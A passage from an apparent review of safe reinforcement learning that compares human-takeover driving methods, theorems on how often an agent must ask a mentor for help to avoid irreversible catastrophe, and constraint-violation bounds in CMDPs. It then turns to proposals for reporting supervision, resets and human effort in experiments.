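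Five participants also rated how relaxed they felt while training the agents, on a scale from 1 to 5. HACO scored 2.3, and IWR, a method that gives extra weight to takeover data, scored 4.5. Yet in the keyboard experiment the person drove for 35,800 steps with IWR and 19,200 with HACO. Waiting for an erratic agent to do something unexpected may be more tiring than driving. PVP, which scored 4.7, was designed without random variation in the agent's actions for this reason.

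The way a person takes over affects the result. When Li and colleagues asked HACO's driver to step in less often and drive for longer each time, the agent's success rate fell from 0.83 to 0.40, although that experiment was a single run.

### What else differs between the methods

The methods without a human driver that HACO was compared with received a reward from the simulator for moving toward the destination and a cost for each collision. On a real road, someone would have to design that reward and build a collision detector. HACO uses a person's judgment instead of the reward and cost, so the comparison is between two kinds of supervision.

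The number of runs also varies. Li and colleagues ran the methods without a driver five times each, HACO three times, and HG-DAgger and IWR once each. HACO averaged 30 violations, with a standard deviation of 11. That spread is small compared with SAC-Lagrangian's 1,840 violations, but HG-DAgger's 38, from a single run, is not clearly worse than HACO's 30.

Later tests of HACO gave conflicting results. *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) reports three runs of HACO with an experienced driver, with 30 violations, a success rate of 0.83 and 8,369 takeover steps, almost exactly the original figures. The paper's own method, which also penalizes sudden braking, had 29.8 violations and 7,759 takeover steps, and took about 65 minutes of the driver's time. But in the PVP experiments, HACO reached a success rate of only 0.36 with a steering wheel, although all three of HACO's developers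 also worked on PVP. Those runs used three times the original learning rate and an eighth of the original batch size, which may explain part of the difference.

Some of the agreement between papers comes from reused numbers. CPO has the same test return, violations and success rate in the EGPO and HACO tables, including the standard deviations, although Peng and colleagues trained for roughly 200,000 steps and Li and colleagues list 1 million. If both tables describe the same runs, and those runs lasted 200,000 steps, CPO's 4,360 violations amount to 22 per 1,000 steps instead of 4.4. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also lists baseline results nearly identical to those of Huang and colleagues. Its new method had 29 violations in 30,000 steps and a success rate of 0.85, but the main table omits takeover steps, so readers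 can't tell whether the driver helped more or less than with HACO.

The counts in EGPO's main experiments leave out a larger item, the training steps and collisions of the instructor itself. This instructor was a PPO-Lagrangian policy that Peng and colleagues had trained for a long time with a specially designed reward. CISR's results similarly leave out the students that its teacher learned from. HACO did not have to train an instructor, because its driver had learned to drive long before the experiment and for other reasons.

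### Separate columns and a real road

*From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2025) introduces H-DSAC, which combines PVP's way of learning from takeovers with an algorithm that predicts a range of possible outcomes for each action. The team tested it in MetaDrive with a steering wheel. Their results table follows the PVP paper's format, with separate columns for human data (takeover steps), total data and safety cost (collisions during training). For methods with a driver, total data also equals the number of steps the driver watched.

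| Method | Human data | Total data | Safety cost | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-DSAC | 14,800 | 50,000 | 32 | 0.83 |
| PVP | 15,700 | 50,000 | 34 | 0.80 |
| IWR | 37,100 | 50,000 | 49 | 0.70 |
| HG-DAgger | 34,900 | 50,000 | 56 | 0.30 |
| DSAC, without a driver | 0 | 1 million | 7,440 | 0.77 |
| SAC, without a driver | 0 | 1 million | 7,940 | 0.73 |
| A person driving alone | 50,000 | 50,000 | 23 | 0.97 |

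These columns work out to 0.64 collisions per 1,000 steps for H-DSAC and 7.4 for DSAC, the algorithm it builds on. DSAC's collision rate was about 12 times as high and its total 232 times as high, at somewhat similar success rates. H-DSAC had slightly fewer collisions than PVP, but the difference is well within the variation between runs. The comparison has no Lagrangian baseline, so it doesn't show how H-DSAC would fare against a method designed to limit collisions.

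In the last row, a person who simply drove for 50,000 steps had 23 collisions, so letting H-DSAC's agent practice under supervision added about nine. Recording the person instead would have avoided those nine, but an agent that only copied the recorded actions never reached its destination in the tests.

The HACO and H-DSAC experiments used different road scenes. HACO's published results look as good as H-DSAC's, with the same success rate, 30 collisions and fewer steps of both kinds. But the conditions in the H-DSAC experiment may have been harder, because SAC had almost three times as many collisions there as SAC with a collision penalty had in HACO's.

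Li, Wang and colleagues also trained a small driverless vehicle on campus roads at Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and cars. A safety driver could take control at any time. The vehicle trained for 100,000 steps at ten steps per second, which comes to 2.8 hours, although the paper gives the duration as about two hours. Takeovers were frequent for the first 10,000 steps and then declined. They rose again at around 50,000 steps, when the vehicle first encountered more complex traffic. After 80,000 steps, it could complete the training route without help, and it later handled a second route.

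A driver who had stopped watching after 40,000 steps, when the vehicle seemed to be improving steadily, would have missed that second rise. The paper plots the takeover rate but does not give the number of takeover steps or collisions on the road. At the simulator's collision rate, 100,000 steps would result in 64 collisions. A driver among real pedestrians would surely take over earlier, so there should be far fewer collisions and a larger share of takeover steps.

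## Theorems that count requests for help

The safety driver in Tianjin had to watch the whole time because nobody could predict when the vehicle would need help. An agent that recognizes unfamiliar situations could ask for help only in those, as AIM's agent tries to do. Several theorems give the number of these requests, called mentor queries, that is enough to keep an agent safe. This number depends on the training horizon, so a number of queries that is small for one experiment can be large for another.

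### Regret and recoverable mistakes

Learning theory usually judges an agent by its regret, which is the reward it loses compared with a reference policy:

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^{\text{ref}}-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

Here $T$ is the training horizon, and the reference is usually the best possible policy. A typical theorem guarantees that regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than $T$, for example as $\sqrt{T}$. The average loss per step then approaches zero as training continues.

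This guarantee allows many mistakes, as long as the total reward they lose grows slowly enough. It depends on the agent being able to recover from each one. Theorists usually assume that rewards are bounded, and that the environment either resets after every episode or lets the agent reach any state from any other. A car that crashes at step 100 and stays wrecked loses nearly all the reward of the remaining steps, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$.

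### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop this assumption. They use "catastrophe" for any harm that nobody can repair. At each step, the agent sees a state $s_t$ and either chooses an action $a_t$ or queries the mentor, in which case it learns the mentor's action and takes it. The payoff $\mu_t(s_t,a_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through the whole run is therefore the product of the payoffs, and regret compares this product for the mentor's policy $\pi^m$ and the agent:

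$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(s_t,\pi^m(s_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,a_t).$$

The product is much stricter than an average. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe per step avoids it on 99.99% of steps, but has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps and practically no chance of getting through a million. Plaut and colleagues therefore want total regret, not just average regret per step, to approach zero as the horizon grows. They also want the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero.

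The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. Everything it learns comes from the mentor's answers. To use an answer in a new state, it needs an assumption called local generalization:

$$\big|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert .$$

In words, an action the mentor would take in state $s'$ is almost as safe in a nearby state $s$ as the action the mentor would take in $s$. The constant $L$ limits how fast the difference in safety can grow with the distance between the two states.

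### Why asking rarely can fail

Plaut and colleagues prove that there is no general solution, even with local generalization. For any algorithm whose share of queries approaches zero, there are environments in which its regret approaches 1. In those environments, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

The proof uses two actions and states drawn at random between 0 and 1. It divides this interval into equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe and the other has a small risk, which is highest in the middle of the section and zero at its edges. The safe action varies between sections without any pattern, so a query in one section gives no information about the others.

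Suppose the agent makes 1,000 queries in a million steps and there are 2,000 sections. At best, it learns the safe action in half of the sections. In the other half it has to guess, so it takes the risky action on about 250,000 steps. With $L=1$, the average risk of such a step is 1 in 8,000, but over 250,000 steps the chance of survival falls to about $e^{-31}$. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of queries, always with twice as many sections as queries.

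| Share of steps with a query | Queries in a million steps | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 27% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 96% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | Over 99.9% |

In this construction, the chance of catastrophe depends only on the share of steps on which the agent asks for help. An agent that asks on 10% of steps has a 27% chance of catastrophe, whether it runs for 10,000 steps or a million. Knowing all the states in advance would not help, because the agent still wouldn't know which action is safe.

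### When the mentor is predictable

The construction works because the mentor's policy can follow any pattern. Many real rules are simpler. If a driver brakes whenever the gap to the next car is below some fixed distance, seeing the driver brake at 20 meters is enough to infer that the driver would also brake at 10.

VC dimension measures this kind of simplicity. It is the size of the largest set of states on which the policies in a class can produce every combination of two actions. The braking rules have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them brakes at 20 meters but not at 10. The policies for the 2,000 sections have a VC dimension of 2,000, and this number grows with the horizon. Plaut and colleagues show that regret and the share of queries can both approach zero if the agent knows a class that contains the mentor's policy, the class has a finite VC dimension $d$, and the states don't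 concentrate too heavily in a few places. If an adversary chooses the states, their result requires the stricter condition of a finite Littlestone dimension.

Their algorithm asks for help in two situations:

1. At random moments, it queries the mentor and gives less weight to every candidate policy that disagrees with the answer. Over time, it follows policies that rarely differ from the mentor's.
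2. When a candidate policy proposes an action, the algorithm looks for the nearest state in which an earlier request about an unfamiliar state led the mentor to choose that action. If even that state is too far away, it asks.

The random queries limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the cost of each one. If states have one dimension and the horizon is a million steps, the algorithm asks at random on 10% of steps and treats a state as familiar within a distance of 0.0001. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it makes about 100 mistakes, each of which adds a risk of at most 0.0001, so the total added risk is about 0.01. For states with $n$ dimensions, the bounds grow with the horizon as

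$$R_T:\ T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}\log T,\qquad \text{queries}:\ T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}\log T .$$

Regret compares the agent with its mentor, so low regret is little evidence of safety if the mentor is careless. If the mentor runs a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe at each step, an agent that matches it perfectly will almost certainly cause a catastrophe within a million steps.

### Queries over 10,000 and a million steps

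The next table shows the power of $T$ in the query bound, without constants or the logarithm. The last row uses twelve dimensions, one for each state variable of the drone mentioned earlier.

| Dimensions of the state | Queries in 10,000 steps | Share of steps | Queries in a million steps | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,200 | 22% | 100,000 | 10% |
| 2 | 4,000 | 40% | 250,000 | 25% |
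| 5 | 6,600 | 66% | 530,000 | 53% |
| 12 | 8,300 | 83% | 760,000 | 76% |

With one dimension, a horizon 100 times as long raises the number of queries by a factor of 46 and cuts the share of steps with a query by about half. A paper could therefore describe the same algorithm as needing many more queries or as asking about half as often. A query count is just as ambiguous without the length of the run. A thousand queries are 10% of the steps in a run of 10,000 and 0.1% of the steps in a run of a million. In the construction with sections, the chance of catastrophe is 27% when the share is 10%, and catastrophe is nearly certain when the share is 0.1%.

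These figures show only how the number of queries grows. If every constant in the full bound is 1, the logarithm raises the figure for one dimension and a million steps to about 1.5 million queries. That is more than one query per step, so at that horizon the theorem does not rule out an agent that asks for help at every step.

The designer also has to choose the horizon before training starts, because the horizon determines both the rate of random queries and the distance at which a state counts as familiar. With one dimension, that distance is 0.002 for a run of 10,000 steps and 0.0001 for a run of a million. In the longer run, 100 stored answers cover at most 2% of the possible states, so the agent asks its mentor almost every time at first and less often later. If such a run were stopped after 10,000 steps, the agent's query rate would be far higher than the 10% in the table.

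### Environments without a way back

An agent that only avoids catastrophe can still be useless, and in the 2024 model its actions are not compared by the states they lead to. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the theory to an agent that must also earn reward, in an environment that never resets and may contain states with no way out. They illustrate the difficulty with "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is $T-1$, nearly the largest possible. Some earlier definitions compare the agent with the mentor only from the agent's current state, so an agent in Hell counts as performing well because no action there could do better.

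The proof connects this problem to the previous one. If the agent's decisions add a total risk of at most $R$ that it ends up somewhere the mentor would not, then it loses at most about $T\cdot R$ in reward, since each step is worth at most 1. An algorithm whose total added risk approaches zero therefore has sublinear regret in reward as well. With an improved algorithm, the bounds on regret and on queries both grow as

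$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

apart from a logarithm in the regret.

For one dimension and a million steps, the power of $T$ in the query bound falls from 100,000 to 32,000, but the corresponding figure for added risk rises from 0.01 to 0.03, so part of the saving comes from accepting more risk. At 10,000 steps, the improved algorithm needs about 1,000 queries, or 10% of steps.

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when states have many dimensions. By this formula, the share of steps with a query falls to 10% after $10^{2n+2}$ steps, which is a million steps for two dimensions and a trillion for five. A trillion steps would take about 3,200 years at ten steps per second. The agent has to ask about every region of the state space because it learns only from queries. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the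 number of queries. They also say that the algorithm needs a perfect test for unfamiliar states, which nobody has, and that it is not ready for practical use.

### An agent that explores through its mentor

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, reached a similar conclusion about exploration with a different argument. They studied agents that eventually act optimally from whatever situation they are in, in every environment that a computer could simulate. This is a weak requirement, because an agent caught in a trap can meet it by acting optimally within the trap. They proved that if the environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever, such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or become "incapacitated", meaning that it loses the ability to destroy itself.

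Suppose an agent tries a sequence of actions ten times and then gives up on it. In another environment, identical up to that point, the eleventh attempt would bring maximal reward forever. The agent must eventually act optimally in that environment too, so it can never give up on any sequence. If each attempt at a dangerous sequence has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%.

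Cohen and colleagues' alternative, Mentee, leaves all exploration to a mentor. It keeps a probability for every possible environment and every possible mentor policy, and estimates how much it would learn from watching the mentor for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. Since there is only a finite amount to learn, the probability of handing over control approaches zero. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor.

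Unlike Plaut and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues give no rate for any finite horizon. If the probability of handing over control at step $t$ were $1/t$, the mentor would act about 10 times in 10,000 steps and 14 times in a million. If it were $1/\sqrt{t}$, the mentor would act about 200 and 2,000 times. The theorem is compatible with either probability because both approach zero.

Mentee can also outperform its mentor, whereas the other two theorems only guarantee performance close to the mentor's. In an experiment on a grid of 100 squares, each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed control to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. It earned more than the mentor did, and more than three agents that explored on their own until they fell into traps.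 But the guarantee covers only exploration, so Mentee could still destroy itself by taking an action that it wrongly predicts will be good.

### Abstaining instead of asking

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025), a follow-up presented at a conference in 2026, removes the mentor. Its agent already has a policy for familiar situations, and at each step it either follows this policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns a reward of 0, while the reward for following the policy is at most 1 and has no lower bound. The agent may follow the policy only in situations close enough to familiar ones, and it stops wherever it has found that the policy does harm. If situations come from a fixed distribution, the agent's regret is sublinear.

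Two negative results show why both caution and familiar situations are necessary. An agent that follows its policy on the first step, whatever the situation, can have infinite expected regret. And if every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, because an agent that abstains doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted.

This agent makes no queries, but it receives a policy that works in familiar situations and an action that is always safe, which a table listing only queries would omit. An assistant that recommends treatments may have such an action, since it may be able to decline a case, but a car in fast traffic can't stay safe by doing nothing.

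### What zero violation means in a CMDP

Theorems for CMDPs usually assume a known safe policy, the theoretical counterpart of a backup controller, instead of a mentor. In 2021, Liu and colleagues proved that one algorithm of this kind has zero constraint violation. The algorithm pads every cost estimate with a generous allowance for uncertainty. It runs the known policy until that policy's padded cost estimate falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit. After that, it chooses the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose padded cost estimates are within the limit.

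Zero constraint violation does not mean that nothing harmful happens, because the limit applies to expected cost. A lemma in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) makes this explicit for the first episode, by combining a policy of known cost with one that might have the highest possible cost. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, each with a cost of at most 1, the limit is 10 and the known policy has an expected cost of 5. The agent can then run a completely unknown policy with probability $w$ if

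$$5(1-w)+1{,}000\,w\le10,$$

which allows about one episode in 200. Even if the robot does something unsafe at every step of that episode, the constraint still holds. Liaw and Plaut note that this kind of exploration requires a bound on the harm in one step and a known safety margin, the difference between the limit and the safe policy's cost. If a single action can do unlimited harm, no positive probability is small enough.

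In *Replicable Constrained Bandits*, Bollini, Genalti and colleagues (2026) study simpler problems in which each round consists of a single decision. They consider a known strictly safe strategy necessary for meeting a constraint in every round, because a learner knows nothing about its options in the first round. They report that regret must grow in inverse proportion to the safety margin, so a policy that only just meets the limit is of little use as a starting point. This penalty disappears if the total violation may grow as $\sqrt{T}$.

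### Violations that cancel out

Liu and colleagues' second algorithm needs only the size of the safety margin, not a known safe policy. It aims for a stricter limit than the real one and relaxes this target as the agent learns. The agent can exceed the real limit in early episodes, so the total violation is bounded but not zero.

In that total, episodes below the limit cancel out episodes above it. If the limit is 10 and the expected cost alternates between 20 and 0, the total violation after any even number of episodes is zero, even though every other episode is far above the limit. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) do not consider such behavior safe in practice. They add up violations only from episodes above the limit and prove a bound that grows as $\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the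 number of episodes. That result requires a known strictly safe policy, according to Zuo, Wang and He (2026) in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) do not need such a policy, but their bound grows as $K^{0.93}$. Ignoring constant factors, it rises from about 5,200 at 10,000 episodes to 380,000 at a million.

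Zuo and colleagues reduced this to nearly a constant, again with a safety margin that starts large and shrinks. In exchange, regret grows as $K^{5/6}$ instead of $\sqrt{K}$. Their algorithm doesn't need a safe policy, but it does need the size of the margin, which someone has to know or estimate.

The table compares these results. OptCMDP is one of the earlier algorithms that Liu and colleagues list. Three rows have no entry in the last column because Zuo and colleagues leave the episode horizon $H$ out of their comparison.

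| Result | Given before learning | Total violation | Regret | Effect of episode horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | Neither policy nor margin | $\sqrt{K}$ | $\sqrt{K}$ | $H^2$ in both |
| Liu and colleagues (2021), first algorithm | Strictly safe policy and its cost | 0 in every episode | $\sqrt{K}$ | $H^3$ in regret |
| Liu and colleagues (2021), second algorithm | Margin | Constant, with cancellation | $\sqrt{K}$ | $H^3$ in regret, $H^5$ in violation |
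| Müller and colleagues (2023) | Strictly safe policy | $\sqrt{K}$, no cancellation | $\sqrt{K}$ | – |
| Müller and colleagues (2024) | No safe policy | $K^{0.93}$, no cancellation | $K^{0.93}$ | – |
| Zuo and colleagues (2026) | Margin | Nearly constant, no cancellation | $K^{5/6}$ | – |

Liu and colleagues analyze the two algorithms from 2021 in the same model, so the two can be compared directly. The last three rows also share a measure of violation. But the constant in the third row and the near-constant in the last describe different quantities, because only in the third can good episodes offset bad ones.

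A constant bound can also be very large. For a small problem with 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per episode and a margin of 1, the bound on total violation for the second algorithm from 2021 is about 200 million, ignoring numerical constants and logarithms. OptCMDP's bound, which grows as $\sqrt{K}$, doesn't reach that value until about two billion episodes. For any shorter run, the algorithm with the constant bound has the weaker guarantee, though either algorithm may do much better in practice than its bound.

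Longer episodes widen the gap. If the episode length $H$ doubles and the margin stays the same, OptCMDP's bound on violation grows by a factor of 4 and the second algorithm's by a factor of 32. If the cost limit and the margin also double, the second algorithm's factor falls to 8. A comparison therefore has to state whether the cost limit is fixed or grows with episode length.

### Safe at the end or safe throughout

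Some theorems concern only the policy that the agent returns at the end. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, ask how many episodes an agent needs before it can return a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and a largest possible safety margin of $\zeta$, their answers are roughly

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ if its cost may exceed the limit by }\varepsilon,\qquad \frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\ \text{ if it may not exceed the limit at all.}$$

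The second number is larger by a factor of $H^2/\zeta^2$. With 1,000 steps per episode and a limit of 25, as in Safety Gym, the margin can't exceed 25, so the factor is at least 1,600. These results are about how much experience a safe final policy requires, so they belong in a different column from the violations in the table above, which happen during learning.

Results from October 2026 differ in the same way. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) applies the limit to each step, so staying well under it at one step cannot make up for exceeding it at another. It requires only that a safe policy exists, and it allows violations during exploration, but their total grows more slowly than the number of episodes. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent first spends a number of episodes on estimation, and any policy it runs in that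 phase may be unsafe. With high probability, no later episode has a violation, so the total is at most the number of estimation episodes times the largest possible violation in an episode, however long training continues. An experimenter who started counting after the estimation phase would report no violations.

These theorems also don't count use of the known safe policy as help. In the small problem above, the bound on how long the first algorithm from 2021 relies on its safe policy is about 20 million episodes, or 200 million steps, again without constants and logarithms. Each of those steps would be a mentor query if a person had to supply the policy's actions, but an existing program could supply them with almost no effort. The mentor theorems assume no such policy and count every answer, but they measure regret against the mentor, while the CMDP theorems measure it against the best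 safe policy. We therefore can't rank the two approaches by their regret bounds, even where the bounds grow at the same rate.

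## Reporting proposals and a full account of supervision

The theorems in the previous section count help and harm in ways that don't match, and so do most experiments. Some researchers have proposed ways to make results reproducible and statistically reliable. Others have proposed limits on the help a method receives, or scores that account for it. No single proposal covers everything that experiments leave out, but most parts of a full account already exist.

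### Reproducible results and reliable intervals

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre, 2020) describes the reproducibility program that NeurIPS introduced in 2019. The program had three parts: a code submission policy, a community-wide challenge to reproduce results, and a checklist that researchers complete when they submit a paper. A result is reproducible if someone else can obtain a similar one with the same code and, where available, the same data.

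A paper can meet this definition and still omit most of the supervision its method received. Suppose a laboratory publishes its code with a safety critic that it trained on 778 recorded violations. Another laboratory can load the critic, repeat the run and get the same low violation count without learning about those 778 violations.

Other proposals concern the variation between runs. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes a 2021 proposal by Agarwal and colleagues to report intervals and use the interquartile mean. This measure drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, so a few unusual runs can't dominate the result.

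With violations, however, the unusual runs often matter most. Suppose eight runs have 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 400 violations. The mean is 53, while the interquartile mean is 4. Someone who trains one robot has a one in eight chance of getting the run with 400. Bista therefore recommends additional measures for safety, such as the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, similarly prefer a measure that includes the worst results when the goal is an algorithm that works reliably on every task.

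Jordan and colleagues also studied how many runs a trustworthy comparison needs. They tested eight standard algorithms on 14 classic tasks, running each combination about 334,000 times, and treated the results as the true values. They drew small samples from them and checked how often the usual 95% confidence intervals missed the true value. They conclude that researchers should not rely on such intervals with fewer than 100 runs per algorithm and task. Identifying the best algorithm can take 1,000 or more runs, unless one is clearly ahead.

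Meeting this standard in safe RL would take a very long time. The CRAX evaluation took two weeks with ten seeds, so 100 seeds would take 20 weeks on the same processor. With HACO, the driving method in which a person takes over from the agent, 100 runs would require 83 hours of a driver's time. Li and colleagues had their drivers rest for at least three hours after each session, so even at two sessions a day, one driver would need 50 days. The 100 runs would also cause about 3,000 collisions, and on physical machines, the extra runs needed for greater statistical certainty would cause harm.

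Large differences don't need 100 runs. A few are enough to distinguish HACO's 30 training violations from SAC-Lagrangian's 1,840. Distinguishing H-DSAC's 32 collisions from PVP's 34 would take far more. If both methods varied as much as HACO, with a standard deviation of 11, a study would need about 470 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two collisions. At 50,000 steps per run, that is more than 600 hours of driving per method.

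Jordan and colleagues recommend that researchers rely less on rankings and do more "scientific testing", meaning controlled experiments that show how an algorithm works. Of 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, 91% compared performance on benchmarks and only 35% included such a test. Changing the amount of supervision while keeping the method the same is a test of this kind, and it can show what the supervision contributed, which a ranking of different methods cannot. Thananjeyan and colleagues did this when they reduced Recovery RL's recorded transitions from 20,000 to 1,000.

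### Tuning, baselines and a known optimum

Tuning can reverse a ranking, as it did in CRAX, so Bista advises giving every algorithm a comparable chance to perform well, which doesn't necessarily mean using the same settings. A paper should state which settings the researchers searched, how many trials they ran, which measure they used to choose the final settings, and whether safety affected the choice.

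Bista also advises matching the baselines to the claim. Having fewer violations than plain PPO proves little about a new safe RL method, because PPO ignores safety. Better baselines include PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, a safety filter and a hand-written safety controller. The same principle applies to supervision. Researchers need a baseline that uses the same driver in another way to show that a method makes good use of the driver, and a baseline without a driver to show that one is worth having.

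The textbook's 12-question checklist covers training steps, computing time, tuning and safety violations, among other things. It has no question about human working time, violations in recorded data, or the training of a teacher.

There appears to be no reporting standard from 2025 or 2026 specifically for safe RL. The closest is a set of recommendations in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey of methods for robots that push, grip or otherwise touch things. It recommends reporting at least task success, violations, their severity, efficiency and the variation between runs. Papers should also describe the tuning, including the number of seeds and the range of important settings. Reporting severity is useful because most violation counts don't distinguish a scratch from a wrecked robot.

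The survey also mentions papers that plot success and violations throughout training. Such plots can show information that final results omit. On CRAX's humanoid task, Tomilin and colleagues found that every method except FOCOPS exceeded the cost limit during training, although all of them met it at the end.

Another recent proposal addresses a different gap. Two methods with similar returns may both be far from the best possible policy, and ordinary benchmarks don't reveal this. Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, therefore choose a policy first and then construct a task for which it is provably optimal. If $c(s,a)$ is the cost of an action and $V(s)$ the total expected cost of following the policy from state $s$, the quantity

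$$c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]-V(s)$$

must be zero for the policy's own actions and never negative for any other. No deviation can then lower the total cost. The researchers hide the policy from the learners and use it only to measure how far each one falls short.

The proposal uses "cost" to mean whatever the task minimizes, not violations, and it doesn't measure supervision. But the hidden policy could also act as a mentor of known quality. Researchers could make a chosen share of its answers wrong and measure how much the value of each query falls.

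### Budgets for advice and resets

A simple way to account for help is to limit it. In *Teaching on a Budget* (2013), Torrey and Taylor let a teacher program advise a student only a fixed number of times, so the teacher must choose when advice will help most.

In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) apply the same idea to resets, a kind of help that most experiments ignore. After each episode, usually every 100 to 1,000 steps, the simulator returns the robot and all objects to their starting positions. With a physical robot, a person may have to do this. Their benchmark, EARL, resets the environment only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps, which they compare to a person stepping in every few hours or days.

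The table shows the final scores, which have a maximum of 1, on three of the six tasks. The standard algorithm is a version of SAC, and the specialized methods practice undoing the task so that they can try it again.

| Task | Steps between resets, rare and frequent | Standard algorithm, rare resets | Best specialized method, rare resets | Standard algorithm, frequent resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
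| Moving a mug | 200,000 and 200 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Closing a door | 200,000 and 300 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Inserting a peg | 100,000 and 200 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The standard algorithm solves the peg task with a reset every 200 steps and fails completely with one every 100,000. If a paper didn't mention resets, readers would credit the success to the algorithm alone. More help isn't always better, since one specialized method scored higher on the mug task with a thousandth of the resets.

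Sharma and colleagues also describe a budget for agents that can get stuck and call a person. The budget starts at $h_{\max}$, and each request $a$ in state $s$ reduces it:

$$h\leftarrow h-c(s,a).$$

Training ends when the allotted supervision runs out. Requests can use different amounts of it, so an hour of a person's time might cover 30 two-minute resets or six ten-minute rescues.

EARL still leaves some help out of this budget. On the three tasks in the table, the agents also receive between 10 and 24 demonstrations. Testing requires resets too, because the researchers test each policy ten times after every 10,000 training steps, always from a starting position. On the mug task, this adds up to 200 test resets for every training reset. Test resets take no effort in a simulator, but with a physical robot, they would make up nearly all of the resetting.

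*When to Ask for Help* (2022) reports the number of resets separately from the number of times the agent asks whether a state is reversible. In one of its mazes, an agent that falls into a trench cannot leave without a reset. Separate counts make sense because a person may need only seconds to answer a question but minutes to retrieve a robot.

### Return on human effort

Instead of fixing the amount of help in advance, Hoque and colleagues divide what a group of robots achieves by the help it received. For $N$ robots and $M$ people, their return on human effort is the expected value of

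$$\frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{\sum_{t=0}^{T} R_t}{1+\sum_{t=0}^{T} h_t},$$

where $R_t$ is the total reward of all robots at step $t$ and $h_t$ is the number of people helping a robot at that step. The 1 prevents division by zero. In the experiments, each completed task earned a reward of 1, and the unit of human time was 100 steps. If 100 robots complete 800 tasks with 40,000 steps of help from ten people, the score is $0.1\cdot800/401\approx0.20$.

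The score is unreliable when people have helped very little. If the same robots complete three tasks before anyone helps, they score $0.1\cdot3/1=0.3$, more than they do after completing 800. Hoque and colleagues found this effect themselves in a task where a robot hand turns a cube. One version of their method scored very high early on, although it had completed few tasks.

The score also depends on the size of the staff. If 20 people shared the same 40,000 steps of help, the score would double to 0.40, because the formula measures effort per person. It is therefore suitable for comparing methods that use the same team, but not methods that use teams of different sizes. The formula also ignores time spent waiting. Ten people on duty for 10,000 steps work 100,000 steps in total, but the formula counts only the 40,000 steps of help.

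Violations affect the score only indirectly. When a robot falls over or drops the cube, a person spends five steps resetting it, so the formula counts the accident as five steps of help plus any reward the robot loses. Hoque and colleagues' method, C.U.R., leaves fallen robots on the ground for the first 250 to 2,500 steps, because people can improve the robots' shared policy more by steering the others. On the cube task, C.U.R. had a higher return on human effort than the alternatives but needed more resets.

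C.U.R. received other help that the score leaves out. It uses a safety critic, which Hoque and colleagues trained on about 20,000 recorded steps per task. The recordings contain 376 violations for a humanoid robot, 63 for a four-legged robot and 47 for the hand. After the main experiment, the trained policies ran for another 10,000 steps on 100 robots, and people only reset the robots. The table compares C.U.R. with Fleet-EnsembleDAgger, which doesn't use a safety critic.

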